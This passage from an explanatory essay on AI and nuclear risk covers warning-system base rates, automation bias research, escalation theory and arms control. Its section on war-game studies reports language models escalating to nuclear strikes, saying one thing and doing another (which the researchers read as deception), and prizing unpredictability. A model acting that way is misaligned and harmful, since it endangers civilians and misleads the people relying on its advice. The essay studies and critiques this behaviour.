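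If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, the same million hours would bring one real alarm and one false one, so an alarm would be real about half the time. If the original system were instead running in a grave crisis, when the chance of an attack within the hour is one in 100, a million such hours would include 10,000 attacks. The system would detect 9,900 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 99% of the time.

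| Situation | Chance of attack in the hour | Report | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in a million | One alarm from the original system | 1% |
| Quiet period, false alarms cut hundredfold | 1 in a million | One alarm from the improved system | 50% |
| Grave crisis | 1 in 100 | One alarm from the original system | 99% |
| Quiet period, two independent systems | 1 in a million | Both raise the alarm | 99% |
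| Grave crisis, two independent systems | 1 in 100 | One raises the alarm, the other does not | 50% |

How much an alarm means depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded, so the same signal from the same equipment means almost nothing in a quiet period and is close to proof in a crisis. People have to estimate that likelihood, because the equipment cannot fully supply it. If leaders put it at one in 100 when it was really one in a million, they will be 99% sure that an alarm is real when it is 99% likely to be false. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described would cause this kind of error, since it raises each side's estimate even if the other's plans have not changed.

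The fourth row shows why American practice calls for two kinds of sensor. In a quiet period, adding a second independent system of the same quality raises confidence in a warning more than cutting false alarms a hundredfold. This safeguard is weaker in a crisis, when there is still an even chance that warheads are on their way if the satellites report an attack and the radar detects nothing (last row).

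### What warning software can learn from

Machine-learning software for missile warning can learn from records of tests and space launches, but not from a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. The only two nuclear attacks, both in 1945, each used a single bomb dropped from an aircraft.

The launch records are still useful for narrow tasks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software is meant to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi cautions that deciding whether a launch is a threat also requires political and military context, which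 the software may lack.

Such tools would probably have helped with some of the Cold War alarms and not others. Software that looked for equipment faults might have caught the erratic numbers of June 1980 quickly. In 1960, software would not have had a long record of moonrises to learn from, because the Greenland radar was too new. The 1979 alarm would have been the hardest, because developers have to train such software on simulated attacks and the false data came from a simulation. The software might well have given a real attack a higher probability than the officers did.

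Testing for false alarms is limited in the same way as testing on simulated crises. American infrared satellites have collected data since 1970, or for about 490,000 hours. If new software raised no false alarms on all of that data, developers could say with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate was below about one in 160,000 hours. Showing that the rate was below one in a million hours would take about 340 years of data. Even then, developers would not know whether the software could detect an attack, especially one by an enemy feeding it false signals.

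### Evidence on automation bias

People also have to decide how much to trust the machine. In a 1999 experiment that Horowitz describes, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse than the ones without it. They missed events when the aid did not alert them, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. A warning officer who relied on a machine in the same way could miss a real attack or report a false one.

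In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in the Patriot's automatic tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. The crews' trust in the system therefore came from organisational habit as well as individual bias.

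Too little trust in machines can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists call the tendency to reject a machine's judgment algorithm aversion.

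Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out who is prone to which mistake. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer, but in some they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

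Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with participants' background in AI, measured by a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to about 25% in the middle of the range and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often.

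The study has two weaknesses as evidence about automation bias. Its main measure is how often people changed their answers, but changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. A fall from 25% to 16% therefore shows less reliance on AI, but not necessarily better judgement. The top of the range also contains few people, since only 25 participants correctly answered both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

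Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. In the easier rounds, the comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% and 8%, after a statistical adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

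Both groups kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. They write that they looked only at trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each did five easier rounds, and about 45% of those rounds included AI advice, so there should be about 1,580 trials with advice in total. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right, and to count keeping a correct answer as rejecting good advice.

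The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, and it is encouraging. It does not prove that military training made the difference, because the cadets knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did. Warning officers also face a harder task. Participants could look at the aircraft and form an opinion before receiving the AI's advice, but Petrov could not see the missiles. He had only the satellites' report, his general knowledge of what an attack should look like, and the fact that the radars had detected nothing.

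Better software could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the earlier example, the improved system raises about one false alarm a century, so no officer on duty would have seen it make a mistake. Suppose officers pass on one in 1,000 of the old system's false alarms as a real attack. The new system would cause more mistaken reports only if they passed on more than one in ten of its false alarms. Improving the system is therefore probably worthwhile even if trust rises considerably, provided that officers keep practising how to question its alarms.

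### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to go through three stages. At first, people expect more of a new technology than it can do and stop looking for its errors. He considers this the most dangerous stage for strategic stability, because armed forces might rely on immature software for early warning. Then accidents and disappointments make people trust the technology too little, even as it improves. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. A warning centre at this stage might ignore software that could expose a false alarm. In the last stage, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with what the technology can do.

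Horowitz calls his model notional and admits that some technologies skip the early hype, and that one bad accident can set adoption back. It is also uncertain whether the cycle ends in calibration. Horowitz and Kahn's 2023 paper described a similar cycle that ended in renewed overconfidence, "albeit a more stable one". Their survey does not settle the matter. It found aversion among people who knew least about AI, overtrust among those who knew a little more, and balance among those who knew most, whereas Horowitz's model starts with overtrust. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how an armed force changes over the years.

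Calibration depends on feedback, so it will be particularly hard for nuclear warning. A weather forecaster who predicts rain learns the next day whether she was right. Warning officers learn about false alarms, but unless there is a nuclear war they never find out how well their system detects an attack. Developers may also replace the software before officers have learned its faults.

Fully calibrated trust may not be the right goal. Horowitz suggests that a little too much doubt about a good system could protect against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. The probabilities above support this for quiet periods, when nearly every alarm from the original system is false. In a real attack, such doubt could make operators slower to believe a correct warning, but a country whose submarines can retaliate later can accept that risk.

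### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and faults spread faster than people can stop them. Scott Sagan applied the idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. NORAD's 1979 alarm is a good example. A test and a live warning system, each harmless alone, were combined by mistake, and the computers automatically sent the result to three countries.

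Horowitz counters that "militaries want their systems to work". He points out that modern armed forces test their equipment strictly, and that difficulty validating AI is already slowing its adoption in the American military. He does not claim this settles the question. People who think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war will see AI as inherently risky, while those who credit planning and training will think the risks manageable.

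His point is a good answer to the fear that generals will carelessly install untested software, but it does not answer Perrow, whose theory assumes that operators want to avoid accidents. NORAD wanted its computers to work in June 1980, but the false alarm still recurred three days later. Testing has its own risks, since the 1979 alarm came from a test. These failures were not isolated. In October 1979, according to the National Security Archive, a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a conference to assess the threat.

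Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, accepted that the warning system's machines would fail and relied on people to catch the failures. In a 1980 memo reported by Time, he told Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give misleading signs of an attack, but he saw no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step because of them.

The record is too short to show that he was right. If each of the four alarms had had a 20% chance of leading to war, all four would still have ended peacefully about 41% of the time. Even with a 50% chance each, that figure would be about 6%. The details are more reassuring than the count, because in each case people found good reasons for doubt within minutes, and none of the alarms came at the height of a crisis like the one in 1962.

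AI could make such failures rarer by spotting faulty equipment. It could also create new connections between systems and spread errors faster, the two conditions that worried Perrow. In 1979, officers learned that the attack warning was false by checking with the crews at the satellite and radar stations. A government that closed its separate lines to those stations because software had merged the sensors would lose that check.

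## Escalation, misperception and language models in simulated crises

A smaller conflict could also grow into a nuclear war without a false alarm. Strategists say a conflict escalates when it intensifies or spreads in a way that at least one side considers significant. They distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 included all three.

President Kennedy escalated deliberately when he announced a naval blockade of Cuba. His navy then escalated inadvertently when it dropped practice depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. Escalation is inadvertent when a government takes a step on purpose without realising how serious it will look to the other side. It is accidental when nobody in charge intended the step, as when an American spy plane got lost near the North Pole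 and strayed over Soviet territory at the height of the crisis.

Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they do little to prevent accidents, and they can make inadvertent escalation more likely by alarming an already nervous opponent.

### Kahn, Schelling and Jervis

In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn described conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis mostly for show to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything they have. Thresholds divided the rungs into groups, and one separated conventional fighting from the first use of a nuclear weapon. Kahn said a country had escalation dominance if it would do better than its opponent at a given level of fighting and had less to fear from going higher. A country losing a conventional war might threaten a small nuclear strike, but the threat is weak if its opponent would win that exchange too.

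The escalation ladder metaphor can mislead because it suggests that both sides see the same rungs and can stop where they choose. Schelling instead treated a crisis as bargaining over a shared risk that neither side fully controls. He also explained how enemies can agree on limits without talking, as long as the limits are conspicuous. In the Korean War, for example, American aircraft did not bomb bases in China, and Communist forces did not attack American bases in Japan. "No nuclear weapons" is a conspicuous limit, but "only a few small ones" is not, because each side may have a different idea of few and small.

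The political scientist Robert Jervis asked what happens when leaders misjudge their opponent. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he contrasted two kinds of conflict that call for opposite policies.

| What a leader does | If the opponent is frightened | If the opponent wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | The opponent feels more threatened and prepares to fight | The opponent holds back |
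| Makes concessions | The opponent relaxes | The opponent demands more |

Leaders often can't tell which column describes their situation, and Jervis found that they tend to err towards the right-hand one. They know their own preparations are defensive and assume the other side knows it too, so they take its counter-preparations as proof of hostility. They also tend to think a rival's actions are more planned and coordinated than they are, which makes an accident look deliberate. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify such blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information.

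### Conventional attacks that hit nuclear forces

The political scientist Barry Posen showed in the 1980s how a conventional war could threaten nuclear forces without anyone intending it. If NATO had fought the Soviet Union at sea, American submarines hunting the Soviet fleet would probably have sunk some missile submarines too. On land, NATO aircraft would have bombed air-defence radars that also warned Moscow of nuclear bombers. Soviet leaders would have seen their ability to retaliate shrinking and might have felt pressure to use their nuclear weapons while they still could. Some of this danger was deliberate, as the US Navy said publicly in 1986 that it would attack Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war.

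James Acton extended the argument in 2018 to equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear war, a problem he calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites look for nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional ones and help defences intercept them. China or Russia might attack the satellites only to get conventional missiles through, but Washington could take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. In its nuclear policy review that year, the United States listed attacks on warning and command systems among those that might lead it to consider using nuclear weapons. Some missiles are entangled too, such as China's DF-26, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An enemy that destroys one may not know which kind of warhead it carried.

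AI could increase this danger by speeding up conventional war, even if no government installs it in nuclear command. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 military targets, and 20 of them also serve the defender's nuclear forces. If its staff can prepare 50 strikes a day, the attacker hits about one of those 20 each day, and the two governments have almost three weeks to notice the problem and talk. If software raises that to 500 strikes a day, the attacker hits about ten of them on the first day, which the defender could mistake for the start of a disarming attack.

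Human review becomes harder at the same time. An officer who needs ten minutes to check a target can check 50 in a long day, but 500 would take more than 80 hours. The Arms Control Association expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgement in this way. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, quotes Tong Zhao, who expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is very short.

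Software could also reduce the danger by removing sensitive sites from the target list faster than any officer could. But it can remove only the sites its users know about, and governments have good reasons to hide which radars and cables their nuclear forces depend on.

The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting plans could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, and states that India "launched such an attack" during its brief war with Pakistan in May 2025. It gives no source for this claim, and the wording leaves unclear whether it means that AI chose the targets.

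Part of the claim is well supported, because India did strike bases that probably have nuclear missions. One of them, Nur Khan, is a hub for transport and refuelling aircraft, but is also close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Social media users also spread a stronger claim, that India bombed a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. A senior Indian air force officer denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The lack of a known release does not settle the question, because a bomb could hit a tunnel entrance without releasing radiation. Even so, the public evidence does not show that India was aiming at nuclear weapons or that AI picked the targets.

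### The first games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, handle escalation. In each simulation, copies of a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in a few cases they used nuclear weapons.

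Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with human experts. A group of 107 national security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in a game with no nuclear options. Language models then simulated the same teams. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones, and their choices shifted with changes to the scenario.

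The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found results similar to Rivera's in 12 later models.

However, small changes to a model's settings or instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that users can steer a model, but not that its judgement improved. In Jervis's terms, they moved the model from the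 top row of the table to the bottom one, which helps against a frightened opponent but may be a mistake against an expansionist one.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

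In every turn, both players went through the same steps without seeing the other's current move:

1. The model assessed the crisis, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models received a description of each option but not the score the program gave it. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Each action at nuclear levels also had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by up to three rungs, and only the player who had the accident knew it was unintended.

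At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side feared a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it to all-out war.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions that matched its announcement |
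|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% |

The 95% figure counts a game if either player crossed the nuclear threshold, whereas the average player did so in 76% of its games. The figure also seems to include every action scored at or above limited nuclear use. Two of the higher rungs are only threats against cities, so a few of the games may have involved no nuclear explosion. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. Payne's program imposed them at random, although Jacobs reports them as actions the models chose against their own reasoning.

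Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. When a player took a nuclear-level action, including a warning, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time. After actual nuclear use, the rate was 18% according to the main text of Payne's paper and 14% according to its appendix.

### Deadlines, deception and reputation

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. This fits Ellsberg's formula, in which a leader who expects to lose by waiting needs less reason to strike.

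Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Players in the first-strike scenario read that success required "decisive nuclear action", so their use of nuclear weapons is unsurprising. Better evidence comes from a scenario about mining rights, whose text did not mention nuclear weapons. Whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn against Claude and ordered a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and it won the game.

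When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's announcements were unreliable at every level, and its private reasoning included "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne compares this to the "madman theory" of President Nixon, who wanted opponents to think he was capable of anything. But the instructions for one of the two countries described its leader as unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been playing the role it was given. Payne replies that the models' styles stayed distinct whichever country they led.

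Payne interprets these gaps between announcement and action as attempts at deception. This interpretation depends on when the opponent sees an announcement, which his paper describes in two ways. In one passage of the appendix, he describes announcements as a way to communicate within a turn, before the opponent acts. In another, he writes that the opponent sees an announcement only on the next turn, when the action is already public. If the second description is right, an announcement could not mislead the opponent about the action it described. It could still build a reputation, since each player saw a record of how often the other's words and actions had matched.

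In the most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only conventional attacks. On turn 19 it announced a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and went through with it, and an accident escalated the campaign to all-out war. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay conventional. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2 did what it had announced on turn 19, so a simpler explanation is that it changed its choice because of the deadline and Gemini failed to anticipate this. Human intelligence services have made the same mistake with opponents who had bluffed before.

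### One model, different results

Other experiments have tested GPT-5.2 under different rules. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for the last move in something like a board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, its leaders expected it to win, and a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation, and asked each model to recommend one of a few options to a real country.

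| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 17% |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same | 100% |
| Touchent | Answers that launched a nuclear attack | 93–100%, depending on the scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers on escalation that recommended nuclear use | Under 2% |

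The last row differs from the others partly because the chance of nuclear use accumulates over repeated decisions. If a player had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, and a game had 40 decisions, the chance of at least one nuclear attack would be 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. A model can therefore look restrained in single answers and still use nuclear weapons in most long games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules. In Payne's game, escalation wins territory, and in Touchent's, it wins the game outright without penalty. Neither game penalizes a player for killing civilians, so any reluctance to do so has to come from the model.

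The language a model works in can also affect whether it launches. In Touchent's game, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, it still launched in 40% of runs in English but never in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs, compared with 37% when he told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

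Jensen and colleagues found that a model's advice also depends on which country it is advising. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The models' inconsistent answers to the same question are harder to defend. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For about a quarter of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

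Two further tests support this. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their models to escalate a border dispute between two nuclear powers. In the first game, the models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal blog test, Fitoussi (2026) tested some models released since Payne's study. In a war scenario, Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing the United States attacked a Chinese missile battery in 10 of 12 runs, despite information that the strike would kill civilians. Playing China in an otherwise identical scenario, it never attacked. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, did not show this bias between nationalities. A blog test with a dozen runs is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test each new model.

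The studies show that a model can move from restraint to nuclear use because of a deadline, a sentence in its instructions or the language it reasons in, and that its users may not anticipate the change. They therefore do not give a single rate at which AI escalates.

### From players to advisers

No government is known to be planning to let a language model lead a country through a crisis. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but such models already advise human strategists. An adviser's errors matter only if people act on them. A sensible president would ignore a recommendation to bomb a city over mining rights, but might not notice that a briefing made the opponent seem slightly more hostile than it was.

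Games between language models are poor evidence of how presidents would act in a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks calls it a "category error" to treat them as war games at all, because war games exist to study how people think under pressure. The games can still be useful for testing how the software behaves, even in situations where nobody intends to use it.

Games with human players are not a firm standard for judging language models, either. The players know that nobody will die, few of them have ever led a country, and the organisers choose the scenario and often judge the results. There are also too few games to estimate precisely how often players would use nuclear weapons. If ten games end without nuclear use, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten games in a row would end without it about 5% of the time (0.74^10). NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026)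 combined human and model players by having fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers play against a Russian team run by ChatGPT. Practising against a model is closer to a plausible use of one.

Leo Keay argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that language models could help leaders think about escalation, because nuclear theory has always rested on a few crises and war games. He supplies a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then runs a scenario, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. In his simulations, countries tend to use nuclear weapons first when they are about to lose a conventional war rather than when their survival is at stake. The nuclear attacks usually stay limited, and the wars often end in stalemate.

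Keay says his exercises with human players reached similar conclusions about when countries would use nuclear weapons first. But he had built lessons from human exercises into the simulation, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears. Hundreds of runs also aren't hundreds of independent pieces of evidence if they all start from the same assumptions. Keay is more convincing when he makes the more cautious claim that the runs can show leaders possible routes into a nuclear war that they had not considered, without predicting which one will happen.

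The Arms Control Association has the opposite worry, that algorithms will give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. On the first day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy's advisers mostly discussed air strikes. The blockade won support over the following days, and the secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped end the crisis, came on the twelfth day. A good language model might have suggested both within a minute, but a president satisfied with its first list would have had less reason to keep looking for other options.

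Which of these happens depends partly on how staff word the question. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and in 14 of the 24 arms control answers. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had not allowed, so the narrowness of the original arms control answers came from the list rather than the models.

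Asking a model for more options raises the chance that one of them will include a nuclear threat. Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of including one, which is roughly the rate at which the two most escalatory models recommended a nuclear threat. A staff that asks five times, to be thorough, has a 67% chance of seeing at least one threat, and may then present it to the president as one of several reasonable choices.

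Jensen and colleagues want future studies to collect experts' answers to the same scenarios and to observe people working with models. One such experiment could give officials the same crisis and randomly assign them to work without software, with a ranked list from a model, or with a model they can question. If officials given the list considered fewer options or settled on one sooner, the Arms Control Association's worry would be justified. Keay's hope would gain support if officials who could question the model found more ways out of the crisis than those without software.

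## Arms control and the pledges on human control

A government has to guess how much a rival relies on a language model in a crisis, though it can test how its own officials use one. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missiles during the Cold War and partly solved it by agreeing on limits that each could check for itself. Since 2022 several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons as AI spreads, but nobody has found a way to check whether they are keeping those promises.

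### Cooperation between enemies

Until about 1960, most people who wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons called for disarmament. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Halperin proposed that enemies cooperate for wider aims: to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for.

Arms control doesn't always require a treaty or fewer weapons. One side might keep its bombers on the ground during a crisis and hope that the other notices and does the same. But a country that gives up missiles while its rival secretly keeps some may end up worse off than if there had been no agreement. Negotiators therefore focused on things that were both dangerous and easy to count.

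### What the treaties counted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between Washington and Moscow produced two agreements in 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes. It did not limit warheads, because satellite photographs showed silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its weapons from them.

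| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT Interim Agreement (1972) | Silos and submarine launch tubes | Satellites | Lapsed in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two defence sites each, later one; interceptors; large radars | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| SALT II (1979) | Launchers and bombers, with lower limits for missiles carrying several warheads | Satellites; signals from missile tests | Never entered into force |
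| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites; inspections | The United States left in 2019 |
| START (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | Satellites; inspections; data exchange; monitors at missile factories | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | Satellites; data exchange; up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

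Satellites were good at finding large structures built where a treaty prohibited them. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, but admitted it in 1989.

Warheads were harder to count because neither side could see how many the other's deployed missiles carried. Both sides could observe missile tests, so the SALT II negotiators agreed that if either side had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying several. This rule overstated the number of warheads on some missiles. Under New START, inspectors could go to a base, be told how many warheads each missile carried, choose one missile and count the covered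 objects on its nose.

Suppose a country declares one warhead on each of 200 missiles but secretly puts a second on 40 of them. An inspector who picks one missile at random has a 20% chance of choosing one of the 40. Over ten such inspections, the chance of catching the violation is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If only two missiles carried a second warhead, the chance would be about 10%, but two extra warheads would hardly matter. The inspections were therefore most likely to catch large-scale cheating, which would do the most harm.

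### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reports that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, when Putin said that the trust behind earlier treaties was gone. The Trump administration let the treaty lapse on 5 February 2026, calling it obsolete because it left out China. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) notes that no agreement now caps the two largest arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century.

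Russia had offered to stay within the old limits if the United States did. On the day the limits expired, the Council for a Livable World, an American advocacy group, pointed out that the two presidents could also restart data exchanges and inspections without a new treaty. But Washington wanted a much wider agreement. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, called for one covering all Russian nuclear weapons, including new kinds, and China's buildup. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, he did not explain where the talks would be held or what each side would gain from them.

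China said in February that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect it to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia, because its arsenal is so much smaller, Space War reported. Trump suggested a cap on all three countries' warheads to Xi in May and said he had received a very positive response. But Trump, Xi and Putin announced no negotiations on a cap when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Negotiators would also have to work around the fact that three countries cannot each match the other two combined.

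The three presidents did promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), sets no date for it and does not mention AI. The presidents also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces that sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 and dismisses it as a recycled vow. In 1985, though, American and Soviet negotiators were already meeting in Geneva, and they completed the INF and START treaties within six years, whereas no such talks are under way now.

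The day after the summit, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or among the three (Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov has questioned whether returning to the old agreements would be useful. He argues that Moscow cannot ignore British and French weapons, because the United States is allied with both countries, while Russia has no military alliance with China (Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*).

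### Hotlines and rules for avoiding accidents

A second tradition of arms control uses confidence-building measures, which are meant to prevent misunderstandings rather than limit weapons. The first well-known one was the 1963 hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to tell each other immediately about any nuclear accident that might start a war, and about unidentified objects detected by their warning systems.

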